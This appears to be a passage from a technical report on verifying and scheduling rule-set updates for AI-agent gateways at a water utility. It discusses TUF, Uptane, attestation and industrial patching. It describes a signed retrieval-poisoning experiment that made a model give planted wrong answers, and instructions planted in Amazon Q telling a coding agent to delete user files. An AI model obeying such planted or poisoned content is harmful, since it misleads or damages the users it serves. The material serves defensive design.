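| Valid newer package | Accepted | Accepted | Passed every check |
| Older package | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number not higher |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number not higher |
| Expired package | Accepted | Rejected | Expiry date had passed |
| Package for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible |
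| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key revoked |
| Signed with the revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected | Signature did not match the named key |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Key not on the device |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected | Hash did not match |
| Search index from another build | Rejected | Rejected | Hash did not match |

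The basic verifier accepted six of the nine attacks and the layered one accepted none. For the valid package, the median checking time was 4.53 milliseconds with the basic verifier and 4.55 with the layered one. The extra checks only compare a few numbers and dates, so even a slow gateway could run them. Converting the passages for searching took the device almost 29 minutes, so the researchers recommend that publishers build packages elsewhere and that the device only check them.

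The researchers added the package that was signed with the revoked key but named the current one after finding a bug in their own first layered verifier during a review. The verifier tried the signature against every key on the device, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. Someone with the revoked key could therefore sign a package, name the current key and pass both checks. The researchers fixed the bug and repeated all the tests, so the perfect score is for the corrected version. The bug is a useful warning that checks can each work as intended and still fail in combination.

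Several assumptions behind the layered verifier remain untested. The researchers assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number, that a crash during installation would not corrupt it, and that the device activated exactly the bytes it had checked. They also assumed that changes to the lists of accepted and revoked keys were authentic. Some of these assumptions could fail without an attacker. For example, a technician who restores a gateway from an old backup may also restore an old sequence number, and version 41 would then pass again. A gateway that has not yet received a key's revocation will keep accepting that key.

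The packages held reference documents, so applying the result to rule sets is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for checks of signatures, hashes, sequence numbers and expiry dates, which do not depend on what the files mean. Compatibility checks would need their own tests, because a rule set has to match a mediator rather than an embedding model.

### Dividing the signing keys

In the experiment, one current key could sign everything. Anyone who stole it could have produced a package that passed every check. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for update systems that limits the damage from a stolen key. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel identified security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update other software.

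TUF divides the publisher's authority into four main roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys should be | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the update files | Offline | Altered or invented files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Offline | Mix-and-match attacks, which combine files that were never current together |
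| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online | Freeze attacks |

A gateway that uses TUF first updates its list of keys. It then downloads the timestamp, a small file that may be all it needs if nothing has changed. If there is a new snapshot, the gateway checks that its hash matches the one in the timestamp, then checks the targets list against the snapshot and the rule set against the targets list. At each step it also checks signatures, expiry dates and version numbers. Because the targets list gives each file's size, the gateway can stop downloading if an attacker tries to fill its disk with endless data.

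Somebody who stole only the timestamp key could keep declaring an old snapshot current, but only until that snapshot expired. The thief would also need the snapshot and targets keys to install a malicious rule set. TUF keeps the timestamp key online because a computer has to use it automatically, perhaps every day, and gives it little power for the same reason.

#### Requiring several signatures

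Each role can also require signatures from several keys. Suppose that a role has three keys, any two of which are enough, and that an attacker has a probability *p* of stealing each one independently. The probability of stealing at least two is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1%, the result is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. The publisher can also lose one key and still sign updates. But the calculation is badly wrong if all three keys are on the same server, because one break-in would expose them all, so the keys need different holders and different machines.

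To replace its root keys, the publisher issues a new root file signed by the required number of both old and new keys. For example, if version 1 of the file requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A device that has missed several replacements applies them in order, so when the utility updates a gateway by hand, the memory stick must contain every root file issued since the last visit.

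If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF cannot repair the damage through its own update channel. Its specification advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines. The utility might then have to send staff to all 2,000 gateways.

Someone who steals signing keys can also carry out a fast-forward attack, signing a file with a very high version number so that every later update from the real publisher looks like a rollback. A gateway with a simple sequence counter, like the one on the Raspberry Pi, could be stuck on the thief's version. In TUF, replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys makes a device delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which lets it accept the publisher's normal version numbers again.

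#### How often to renew the timestamp

In the blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls the regular renewal of signatures (the "heartbeat") by far the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat it addresses as pretty narrow. The publisher has to run a signing service indefinitely, and if the service fails, devices will report the outage as a possible freeze attack.

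The threat is broader for safety rules, since hiding an update is an easy way to keep a known gap open. An attacker who controls the network can do this without stealing a key. A timestamp limits how long the attack can go unnoticed. If the utility's 1,600 online gateways receive timestamps that expire after two days, an attacker can hide version 43 from them for at most two days before they report a problem. The monthly gateways need a timestamp that lasts more than 31 days, so an attacker could hide an update from them for that long. The hand-updated gateways need one that lasts until the next visit, so it gives them little protection.

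TUF's *Security* page recommends that trust expire unless somebody renews it. TUF leaves the device's response to expiry up to the software that uses TUF. That software could simply raise an alert. A stricter design would stop the agent, which would give the publisher a way to shut devices down.

### Two repositories for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, some too weak to do all of TUF's checks, and the maker needs to send different software to different cars. Uptane, a standard for updating ground vehicles, adapts TUF to these conditions by using two separate stores of signed information.

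The image repository holds the software files and their signed descriptions. People control it and change it fairly rarely. The director repository selects the files each vehicle should install. It is mostly automatic and uses a database of vehicles and their parts. Because it signs its instructions on demand, its keys are more exposed than the image repository's.

The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories list the same length, hashes, hardware type and release number for it. An intruder who controls only the director can choose among files that the image repository has approved but cannot add a new one, and an intruder who controls only the image repository cannot order a vehicle to install anything. Uptane's design assumes that attackers may take over either repository but not both.

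Weaker computers in the vehicle may do "partial verification", checking only the director's file list. This gives them much less protection against an attacker who has stolen the director's keys and can send them messages inside the vehicle. A mediator on a gateway should be able to do the full check, since the layered checks took little time on a Raspberry Pi.

Uptane also requires each vehicle to send back a signed list of its installed software. The entry for each computer includes the file's hash, the latest time that computer could verify, any attack it detected, and a number that changes with every report to prevent anyone from resubmitting an old one. The utility could use similar reports to find gateways that are still running version 41. It could also copy Uptane's division between repositories. The publisher's staff would sign rule sets for the image repository, and a server at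 the utility would act as director, deciding which gateways get each version and when. This arrangement would suit a staged release, because the director could instruct 20 gateways on one day and 300 on another without anyone signing the rules again.

### What the IETF manifest adds

Moran and colleagues describe an update manifest for devices that may have little memory, a slow connection and no reliable clock. The manifest must include a sequence number, the file's size, format and hash, the place to store it, and a signature. They recommend including identifiers for the vendor and the type of device. The expiry date is optional because it works only on a device with a secure source of time.

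The manifest can contain a small file, such as configuration data, which would suit a rule set of a few lines. It can also carry signatures from several parties with different rights, so a device could require the operator's signature as well as the publisher's. The device has to prevent any change to the manifest between checking it and using it, or an attacker could swap the contents after the checks pass.

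The document describes the information but not how to encode it. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a compact encoding in which the manifest is a short series of commands, such as "compare this value" and "copy this file", so a small device needs only a simple program to follow it. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved an earlier version as a proposed standard, but the text was still a draft in June 2026.

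The author signs the manifest before it is distributed, so the servers that store or forward it do not have to be trustworthy. An intruder on such a server can block an update but cannot alter it without detection. This matters for C3 and C4 devices, whose updates may pass through several computers and a memory stick.

Under the draft, a device should choose the latest valid manifest but may use the next latest if that one fails. A gateway could therefore return to its previous rule set after repeated crashes and still be protected against rollback attacks. However, an attacker who can crash the mediator on purpose could bring the old rules back, so the gateway should allow the exception only for the last version that worked.

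### A poisoned package with a valid signature

The eleventh package in the Raspberry Pi experiment contained false information but had a valid signature from the publisher's current key. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis picked 30 questions that a three-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and released the result as a normal update.

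Both verifiers accepted the update because it was new, unexpired, compatible and properly signed. The model's correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to none. It gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. On average, the false passages filled 2.9 of the three search result slots.

Checks on the answers did not help much either. One check blocked questions whose best search result had a match score below 0.50, but the false passages repeated the questions and scored 0.80 on average. Two others tested whether the stored text supported the answer. Together they reduced the number of successful attacks only from 14 to 13, because the false passages did support the false answers. The attack was fairly crude, and a careful human editor might have noticed it. The experiment also did not look for the smallest number of passages that would work,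 but it still shows that a signature cannot establish whether the contents are true.

A gateway can do somewhat better with action rules. If it ran Zhan and colleagues' comparison of the old and new rules before activating an update, someone who stole the publisher's key could not give agents new powers unnoticed, though a ban on pump restarts would still pass the comparison. Running the golden pool on the gateway would catch such a ban if the pool's examples included restarting a pump and the thief could not also use the key to change the pool.

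### When attackers reach the publisher

Attackers have used trusted update channels many times. Moran and colleagues concede that once a trusted publisher is compromised, "the possibilities for defense are limited". Some of the remaining defences work before the publisher signs a release, and others help outsiders notice a bad one.

A release log is a public list of everything a publisher has released, so anyone can check what they received against it. The log's software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list. Changing or removing an old entry changes that final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier copy of the hash can detect the tampering. Proving that one release is in a log of a million releases takes about 20 hashes, which fit on a memory stick with the update. If devices refuse releases that are missing from the log, an attacker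 cannot send a special version to one victim without leaving a public record.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. An independent party can rebuild a release and compare its hash with that of the published file. A mismatch shows that something changed between the source code and the released file.

Four attacks show how much the choice of defence depends on where the intruder gets in.

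M.E.Doc was accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. In 2017, attackers took control of its update server and distributed versions with a hidden entry point. On 27 June, they used that entry point to spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world. The security company ESET traced the first infected update to April and thought the attackers probably had access to the program's source code.

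SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders put malware on the company's build system, where it replaced a source file while Orion was being compiled. SolarWinds then signed the infected program with its real key and began releasing it in updates in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The security company FireEye exposed the attack that December.

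In July 2025, an outsider added instructions to the public source code of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding agent that runs on programmers' computers. The instructions were for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included them in an official release, but according to the company, an error in the code prevented them from running.

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives a timeline of the 24 March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that many agents use to call language models from different companies. Attackers used a stolen publishing token to release an infected version at 10:39 UTC and a more aggressive one 13 minutes later. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed.

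| Case | Safeguard most likely to have helped | Would waiting a week have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Signing keys kept away from the update server, so that control of the server was not enough | No, the first infected update went unnoticed for about ten weeks |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A reproducible build, since a rebuild from the clean source would not have matched | No, discovery took about nine months |
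| Amazon Q, 2025 | Independent review of the source before release | Only barely, since Amazon took about a week to replace the release |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | A second key, so that one stolen token could not publish a release | Yes, discovery took 69 minutes |

The M.E.Doc entry is less certain than the others, because separate keys would not have stopped the attackers if they could change the source code before anyone signed it. A release log would have shown staff at M.E.Doc or LiteLLM a release they had not made, as long as somebody was watching the log. It would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds itself published the infected version and would have logged it as an ordinary release.

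Waiting to install an update helps only if someone else installs it first and notices the problem. LiteLLM's attackers made a mistake that crashed a computer, and an attack without that mistake could have lasted much longer. Delaying an update to a safety rule also leaves the original danger in place, so a week's wait that makes sense for a software library could be a bad choice for the alarm fix.

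The SolarWinds case also shows that storing keys securely is not enough. Many publishers keep a signing key in a hardware module that does not expose it. But an intruder who controls the computer attached to the module can change a file just before the module signs it. For large fleets and critical equipment, Moran and colleagues therefore recommend preparing manifests in a protected environment such as an air-gapped computer. They specify that a networked computer with a hardware module does not qualify.

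Rule sets are easier to protect than the software in these four cases because they are short and readable. Two of the publisher's engineers, working on separate offline computers, could each read the lines that changed between versions 42 and 43, confirm that the new version's hash matches that of the version that passed the tests, and sign with their own keys. This might add an hour to a release, but an intruder would then have to deceive or compromise both engineers.

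Filter models cannot be read this way, and the file that runs may not be the one people reviewed. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026) points out that developers often compress and optimise a model for a particular device after the inspection, which produces a different file. The publisher should therefore test and sign the final version for each type of gateway, as well as the original.

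### Proving what a device is running

All these checks happen on the device, so an operator has to rely on the device's own report of the outcome. Malware on a gateway could report version 43 while the gateway is running version 41. Attestation makes such a false report harder to produce by having a protected chip provide evidence of which software is running.

As the gateway starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and passes the hash to the chip. The chip keeps a running value, *r*, which ordinary software cannot set directly. For each new hash *m*, it calculates:

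*r*ₙₑ𝓌 = H(*r*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ *m*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. The final value depends on every piece of software that started and the order in which they started. To check a gateway, the operator's server sends it a random number. The chip signs that number and the running value with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the value with the one it expects. An old answer fails because it contains the wrong random number.

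Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* separates attestation from provenance, which is evidence of where a file came from and how it was built. An operator needs both, because an approved system can load a poisoned file, and a good file can run on a compromised system. Microsoft also recommends giving a device its passwords and keys only after it passes attestation, and only for a limited period. A gateway that fails its next check loses access to the database or the pump controls without a site visit.

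The chip records only what the software measures. If the measurements cover the mediator but not its rule set, a gateway with the old rules will still pass. Measuring the rule set too would fix this, but every local change would then alter the result. For instance, a sandbox's policy legitimately changes when an operator approves a new address for an agent in OpenShell. The utility would need to measure the publisher's rules and its own additions separately, or it would get so many false alarms that staff stopped investigating them.

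A measurement taken at startup can also be out of date an hour later if an intruder has changed the running program in memory without restarting it. More frequent checks reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. They are hardly practical on an air-gapped gateway, because staff have to carry the random number in and the signed answer out, and the program may change before anyone checks the answer.

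Attestation also cannot show that the approved software works properly. Every computer that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage was running a genuine CrowdStrike file. Attestation cannot show that an agent is using its permissions properly either, because a hidden instruction in a document can redirect the agent without changing any measured file.

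## Deciding whether to install now, later or not at all, as industrial plants do

A gateway can confirm that an update is genuine and current, but somebody still has to decide whether and when to install it. Office laptops usually install updates automatically. Industrial plants more often wait for a suitable moment, and sometimes skip an update altogether. They have made these decisions for years for the computers that run pumps, furnaces and power stations, so the water utility can borrow a lot from their procedures.

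### Why plants wait

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Many of them run day and night, and a restart that would interrupt an office worker for five minutes can stop a production line. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), most organisations install patches during maintenance shutdowns they had already planned. These may come every quarter, every year or less often. Some critical systems never shut down, so their owners cannot install any patch that requires a shutdown.

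Each patch also takes a lot of work. For every product it owns, a plant has to find out what the patch changes, install it on a test system, make backups before and after, test again and document the result. The plant may also have to wait for its supplier to approve the patch. A Windows patch can stop the supplier's control software from working, so the supplier tests the two together first. Old systems may have no patch at all, because control systems often stay in use for decades, long after the supplier has stopped supporting them.

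The physical consequences of a bad patch are the strongest reason to wait. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a patch can remove a vulnerability but introduce a greater risk to production or safety. The pacemaker update involved a similar trade-off.

Stouffer and colleagues accept automatic antivirus updates for a plant's ordinary workstations and backup servers if the updates come from a server inside the plant's own network. For controllers and other machines with specialised software, they advise following the supplier's recommendations and testing each update offline if possible, for example on a backup operator screen before the main one. Antivirus updates closely resemble updates to a gateway's rule set. By the same reasoning, a gateway could accept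 new rules automatically if its agent only drafts reports, but should wait until the rules have been tested if its agent commands pumps.

### From inventory to recorded deferral

IEC's report divides the decision between the supplier and the plant's owner. A patch that passes the supplier's tests is "approved". The owner then runs its own tests, and only a patch that meets the owner's standards becomes "authorized". An authorized patch becomes "effective" when the owner posts it for use, and "installed" once it is on the device. An owner can therefore reject a patch that the supplier has approved.

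The table below combines the steps in IEC's report with those that Stouffer and colleagues recommend. The last column adapts them to the alarm fix.

| Step | What the plant does | What the water utility could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every device that can take updates and the version installed on it | Record the rule set, mediator version and local additions on all 2,000 gateways |
| Applicability | Checks regularly for new versions and whether the supplier considers them compatible | Find out which agents can change monitoring, and by which routes |
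| Testing | Tries the patch on a system that accurately reflects the real one | Use a spare gateway connected to the same model of pump controller |
| Scheduling | Picks the next opportunity that operations and safety allow | Avoid storms and gateways where a sensor replacement is under way |
| Installation | Makes backups and installs the patch | Keep the previous rule set on the gateway |
| Verification | Tests the system again before returning it to service | Check that the agent cannot switch off a test alarm without approval but can switch it on |
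| Recorded deferral | Documents any delay and chooses compensating controls for the meantime | Write down the reason, the temporary protection and the date of the next review |

The IEC recommends updating the records at least quarterly. Quarterly updates are too slow for the utility, where gateways may run three different rule sets in the same month.

Stouffer and colleagues want knowledgeable OT staff to decide when and how to install patches, and they suggest keeping automated patching of OT separate from patching of other systems. At the utility, the decision would then belong to people who know, for example, that a certain plant cannot lose a pump on a Friday evening. They could not realistically test every rule set at 40 plants within a week, but they could group plants with the same equipment and test each rule set once per group. A plant with an unusual controller would still need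 its own test.

### The 35-day periods in the electricity grid

North American grid companies have to follow a stricter version of this procedure. *Cyber Security — System Security Management* (CIP-007-6), a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sets patching rules for computer systems whose failure would have a high or medium impact on the grid. At least once every 35 days, a company has to check its chosen sources for new security patches and decide which ones apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that evaluation, it has to install each applicable patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way, or revise an existing plan.

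If a supplier releases a patch just after one evaluation, up to 70 days can pass before the company has to install it or adopt a plan to mitigate the flaw. Carrying out the plan can take longer still, because NERC requires a timeframe but sets no maximum. The timeframe can be an event, such as the next scheduled outage of at least two days. NERC recognises in its guidance that installing a patch is sometimes a greater risk to the grid than leaving the flaw in place, and that companies may refuse changes during threatening weather or high demand. But a company must carry out its plan on time unless a designated senior manager or that manager's delegate approves a revision or an extension.

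A critic writing for Energy Central, an energy-industry site, objects that the rule ignores how much risk each patch addresses. A company has to spend time on a patch that removes almost no risk, even if it has a more dangerous problem that the rule does not cover. The objection is fair, and it would apply even more to rule sets, which can change every week. But a fixed period also prevents a company from quietly putting off a decision indefinitely.

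The same standard separately requires companies to have a documented process for testing and installing new antivirus patterns, the closest thing it covers to agents' rules. NERC's guidance says that some operator workstations that use memory sticks may benefit from getting the latest patterns at once, with minimal testing. Other machines need thorough tests first, because a false alarm could make them unavailable. These tests check whether the update harms the system, and the company does not have to check that it detects malware. The utility could divide testing in the same way, with the publisher showing that a new rule stops agents from silencing alarms and the utility checking that it does not interfere with the pumps.

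Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, from the body that oversees compliance in Texas, repeated the 35-day evaluation duty in 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that in March federal regulators approved eleven revised standards, which make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine and take effect on 1 April 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) predicts that some of the most significant practical changes will come under CIP-007, so grid companies will have to check their patching procedures against the new text.

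### How plants patch in practice

Survey figures on patching are hard to reconcile. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports a 2024 survey of 150 executives by the security company TXOne Networks, in which 85% of organisations did not patch regularly and most installed patches quarterly or less often. In TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), a survey of 200 executives, 90% said they updated frequently. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The surveys probably differed in their questions or samples, and executives may interpret "frequently" differently.

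The 2026 survey's coverage figure is more informative. Only 24% of organisations said their updates reached more than 90% of their equipment. Under its timetable, the water utility would have updated 80% of its gateways by day 7 and 95% by day 38, so it would join that group only after the gateways that synchronise monthly had done so. The survey also found that 88% of organisations keep old equipment in service and protect it with compensating controls.

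*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, an independent training company, shows a similar pattern. Programmes for managing vulnerabilities cover the upper levels of a plant's network moderately well, but cover less of the equipment nearer the physical process. Sites with mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. The rules may explain some of the difference, though regulated sites may also have more money and staff.

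In *Launched* (2026), Dragos, which sells security services to industrial companies, sorted the OT vulnerabilities of 2025 by urgency. It judged that 3% needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control, and 27% were not worth fixing (figures are rounded). A quarter of the suppliers' advisories offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk.

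These proportions would not transfer directly to agents. Many OT flaws are harmless in practice because an attacker cannot reach the device, but an agent is already inside the plant and has permission to act, so the share of urgent problems could well be higher. Still, a publisher that labels every new rule "urgent" would be asking for a very different way of working from what plants are used to.

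### Safety controllers and their key switches

The closest industrial parallel to an agent's rule set is the program in a safety instrumented system. Such a system has sensors, a controller and valves separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. If the pressure in a tank passes a set limit, the safety controller closes the feed valve, whatever the main control system is doing. A mediator similarly enforces limits on the agent and should keep doing so when the agent malfunctions.

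Before a plant changes one of those limits, IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires it to analyse how the change could affect safety and get an authorised person's approval. Engineers then make the change, test the affected safety functions and update the documents. US workplace rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals also require the plant to record the technical reason for the change and how long it will last, and to inform and train the affected staff before starting up again. If engineers have to disable a safety function while they work, the plant needs another protection, such as a person who watches the pressure gauge and can shut the process down by hand.

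The full procedure would be too slow for most agent rules. A pressure limit may stay the same for ten years, but an agent's rules have to change as the agent gets new tools and new kinds of request. The utility could reserve the full procedure for the few rules that protect essential functions, such as those on chlorine alarms and pump restarts, and use a lighter one for the rest.

Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch. On the Triconex controllers sold by Schneider Electric, an engineer turns the key to "Program" to load new logic and back to "Run" afterwards. In the Run position, the controller is supposed to reject new programs sent over the network, so that a remote intruder cannot load one unless somebody at the plant turns the key.

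#### What Triton showed

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex controllers. From there they ran malware, later named Triton, that communicated with the controllers the way Schneider's programming software does. The key switches were in the Program position, so the controllers accepted the attackers' code.

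The attackers then seem to have made a mistake. In August, a check between a controller's redundant processors failed, and the safety system shut down the plant, as its designers intended. The owner investigated, and the security company FireEye made the attack public in December. If the check had not failed, the attackers might have been able to disable the protection against a fire or a gas release and then cause one.

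The switch would probably have blocked the attack if it had been set to Run, so the failure was largely due to the habit of leaving the key in Program, which saves an engineer a walk each time the logic changes. Turning the key back later would not have shut the attackers out. US government analysts found that once Triton's code was in a controller's memory, it could accept further commands whatever the key's position.

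A key switch could protect a gateway's rule set too, but technicians would be more likely to start leaving the switches on because there are so many gateways. The utility has an average of 40 online gateways at each plant. If a technician needed five minutes to reach and turn each switch, and another five to turn it back, one update would take almost seven hours per plant.

The gateway could instead require the key only for the most dangerous changes, which are any rule that widens an agent's permissions and any change to the list of actions that must stay possible, such as restarting a pump. These should be rare enough for staff to keep using the switch properly. The gateway could accept most added prohibitions over the network. Permission to load rules should also expire automatically. Stouffer and colleagues suggest automatic timers for temporary remote access to a plant, and a similar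 timer could close the gateway to new rules an hour after somebody turns the key. An alert to the control room would help if the timer failed.

### Compensating controls in practice

While a plant waits, it relies on compensating controls. IEC's report gives disabling or removing a vulnerable feature as an example. A plant can also block a network route, take away a user's access or have staff watch the equipment more closely. According to NERC's guidance, one measure can cover several flaws. If three flaws depend on the same background service, disabling that service deals with all three, and the company does not need a separate plan for each.

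Plants often have to devise these protections themselves. Dragos reports that it supplied alternative protections for 52% of the advisories it reviewed in 2025 because the suppliers' advice was missing or inadequate. An operator of AI agents could easily be in the same position, particularly if its publisher is slow to accept that a rule has failed.

The utility has already chosen a compensating control by removing its agents' access to monitoring settings where it could. This control has to cover all three ways of switching monitoring off. It also makes more work for technicians, who must now change those settings by hand whenever they replace a sensor.

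Temporary controls tend to weaken. A technician who is tired of the extra work may restore the agent's access for one job and forget to remove it, or a software upgrade may restore it without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore test the control regularly, ideally by having an agent on each type of gateway try to switch off a test alarm. The control also needs an end date, because without one the plant may go on relying on a protection that nobody has checked for years.

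### Changing code without a restart

Some of the delay would disappear if plants could install a patch without stopping anything. Hotpatching allows this by changing a program while it runs. It is common on large computers, but it is difficult in machines where finishing a calculation a fraction of a millisecond late can be dangerous.

*Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotpatching system for the small computers in cars. A normal update erases and rewrites a computer's stored program, which can leave the computer unusable if the power fails during the update. Carmakers may also need months to check the whole system again, because a change to one task can delay others. The researchers designed their hotpatching system to limit both problems in advance.

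Before the car leaves the factory, their tool inserts a placeholder at the start of each function in the program. When a function runs, its placeholder checks for a patch. A patch can run before the original code or replace it, and it applies only to the tasks that its developer names. For example, if a braking task and a logging task share a function, a patch can change the function for logging without changing it for braking.

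Each task's schedule also includes spare time, during which the processor idles if there is no patch. A patch's running time comes out of this spare time, so the whole task takes about as long as before. This works only if developers have measured the running times correctly and the patch fits into the time available.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a car-grade circuit board with two operating systems. They fixed seven real vulnerabilities, and the patching mechanism added less than four microseconds each time a patched function ran. They also installed a patch while the board ran a simulated braking task, which never missed its 500-microsecond deadline. Saving the patch blocked the memory for at most about 69 microseconds, because the system adds new patches after the old ones and does not erase anything. Erasing a section would have blocked it for about 5,900 microseconds, almost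 12 times the braking deadline.

Some of the patched functions became much slower. One took 6.0 microseconds instead of the 1.6 it would have taken with an ordinary fix, though another slowed by only 3%. The system also cannot fully withdraw a patch. A developer can replace it with an empty one, but this does not undo changes the patch made to stored data. Liu and colleagues did not test the system in a real car and have no safety certification for it. They think the approach would also suit industrial controllers and medical devices, but have not tried it on either.

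Many of an agent's action rules can already be updated while the agent is running, so most of the delay in updating rule sets comes from testing. The more useful idea in Patchlings is therefore its limit on what a change can affect. If the mediator guarantees that a new rule can affect only requests to change monitoring, the operator needs to test those requests thoroughly but can test others much less. A rule that applies to every command would need much broader testing.

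### What a day of waiting costs

An operator can compare the cost of waiting with the benefit of testing. The following figures are invented. Suppose that, under the old rules, each gateway has a probability of 0.00001 per day of a dangerous event, such as a pump failing because an agent had silenced its alarm, and that each event costs €500,000. Waiting then costs an average of €5 per gateway per day:

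0.00001 × €500,000 = €5

Across 2,000 gateways, this means one event every 50 days.

Suppose also that an untested update has a 3% chance of being faulty on a gateway, that testing reduces this to 1%, and that a fault costs €5,000. Testing is then worth €100 per gateway:

(0.03 − 0.01) × €5,000 = €100

The benefit equals the cost of waiting after 20 days. More generally, if *p* is the daily probability of a dangerous event, *C* its cost, *q*₀ and *q*₁ the chances of a fault before and after testing, and *F* the cost of a fault, the break-even time *T* is:

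*T* = (*q*₀ − *q*₁)*F* / (*pC*)

The seven-day deadline makes sense with these figures. A week of waiting costs €35 per gateway and testing saves €100, so the utility gains €65 per gateway, or €104,000 across the 1,600 gateways that are online.

Twenty days is the maximum for the whole test, but the best length is usually shorter because testing tends to find the most faults in the first days. Each day costs €5, so another day is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a fault by more than 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth €5. If two days of tests reduced the chance from 3% to 1.4%, and five more reduced it to 1%, those five days would save €20 and cost €25, so the utility would do better to install the update after two days.

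The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. In the table, the compensating control prevents 90% of dangerous events and costs €1 per gateway per day in extra work, except where its cost is listed as zero.

| Situation | Cost of waiting per gateway per day | Value of testing per gateway | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €5 | €100 | 20 days |
| With a control that costs nothing | €0.50 | €100 | 200 days |
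| With the control | €1.50 | €100 | 67 days |
| Events ten times as likely | €50 | €100 | 2 days |
| Events ten times as likely, with the control | €6 | €100 | 17 days |
| Events a tenth as likely | €0.50 | €100 | 200 days |
| Faults strike everywhere and cost ten times as much each | €5 | €1,000 | 200 days |

#### An error in the event rate

Nobody knows the exact probability of a rare agent failure, so the utility's estimate could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten. If events are ten times as likely as it thinks, a week of testing without a compensating control costs €350 per gateway and saves €100, a net loss of €400,000 across 1,600 gateways. With the control, a week of waiting costs €42 per gateway, which is still less than the €100 saved. The control is therefore useful even if the original estimate was right, because it makes the seven-day plan reasonable across a wide range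 of estimates. It also makes the last five days of testing in the earlier example worthwhile, since they would now cost only €7.50.

The operator's own history can narrow the range. If the 2,000 gateways had run the old rules for 180 days, or 360,000 gateway-days, without a dangerous event, the 3/*n* estimate implies that the daily probability would probably be below 0.000009, slightly less than the original figure. But this evidence is reliable only if staff would have noticed every event and the agents had the same model and tools throughout. An agent given access to monitoring last month has only a month of relevant history.

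The rate may also change during the wait. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites a Dragos finding that the median time from a vulnerability's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025. A 20-day test would end just before the median, but an exploit could still appear during the test. If attackers can use the flaw, an operator should plan for the risk of waiting to rise sharply soon after disclosure. The alarm failure can happen without an attacker, so its rate depends more on how often technicians make the risky request.

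#### Faults that strike every plant together

So far the calculation has treated each gateway separately. If faults are independent, a 1% chance of a fault in each gateway means about 16 failures among the 1,600 online gateways, costing €80,000 in total. If all the gateways share the same fault, as the computers in the CrowdStrike outage did, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 1,600 fail. The average cost is still €80,000, but a failure of all the gateways would cost €8 million.

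In reality, the average would rise too. Staff can restart a few pumps by hand, and neighbouring plants can supply some of the missing water, but neither is possible when 40 plants fail on the same day. If each failure then costs €50,000 instead of €5,000, testing is worth €1,000 per gateway, and the break-even time is 200 days.

This does not mean that the utility should test for 200 days. A staged release deals with shared faults much more cheaply. Suppose that the utility installs the tested update on 20 varied gateways and holds back the other 1,580 for a day. The extra day costs €7,900. If it reveals half of the remaining shared faults, it saves an average of €395,000:

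0.5 × 0.01 × 1,580 × €50,000 = €395,000

Even if a failure cost only €5,000, the extra day would save €39,500.

#### When not installing is reasonable

The calculation also helps with the 100 gateways that staff update by hand. Suppose a visit costs €200 per gateway. The tested update still has a 1% chance of causing a €5,000 fault, which adds an expected €50. At the original €5 a day, the update pays for itself in 50 days, so it is worth installing unless the gateway will be replaced before then.

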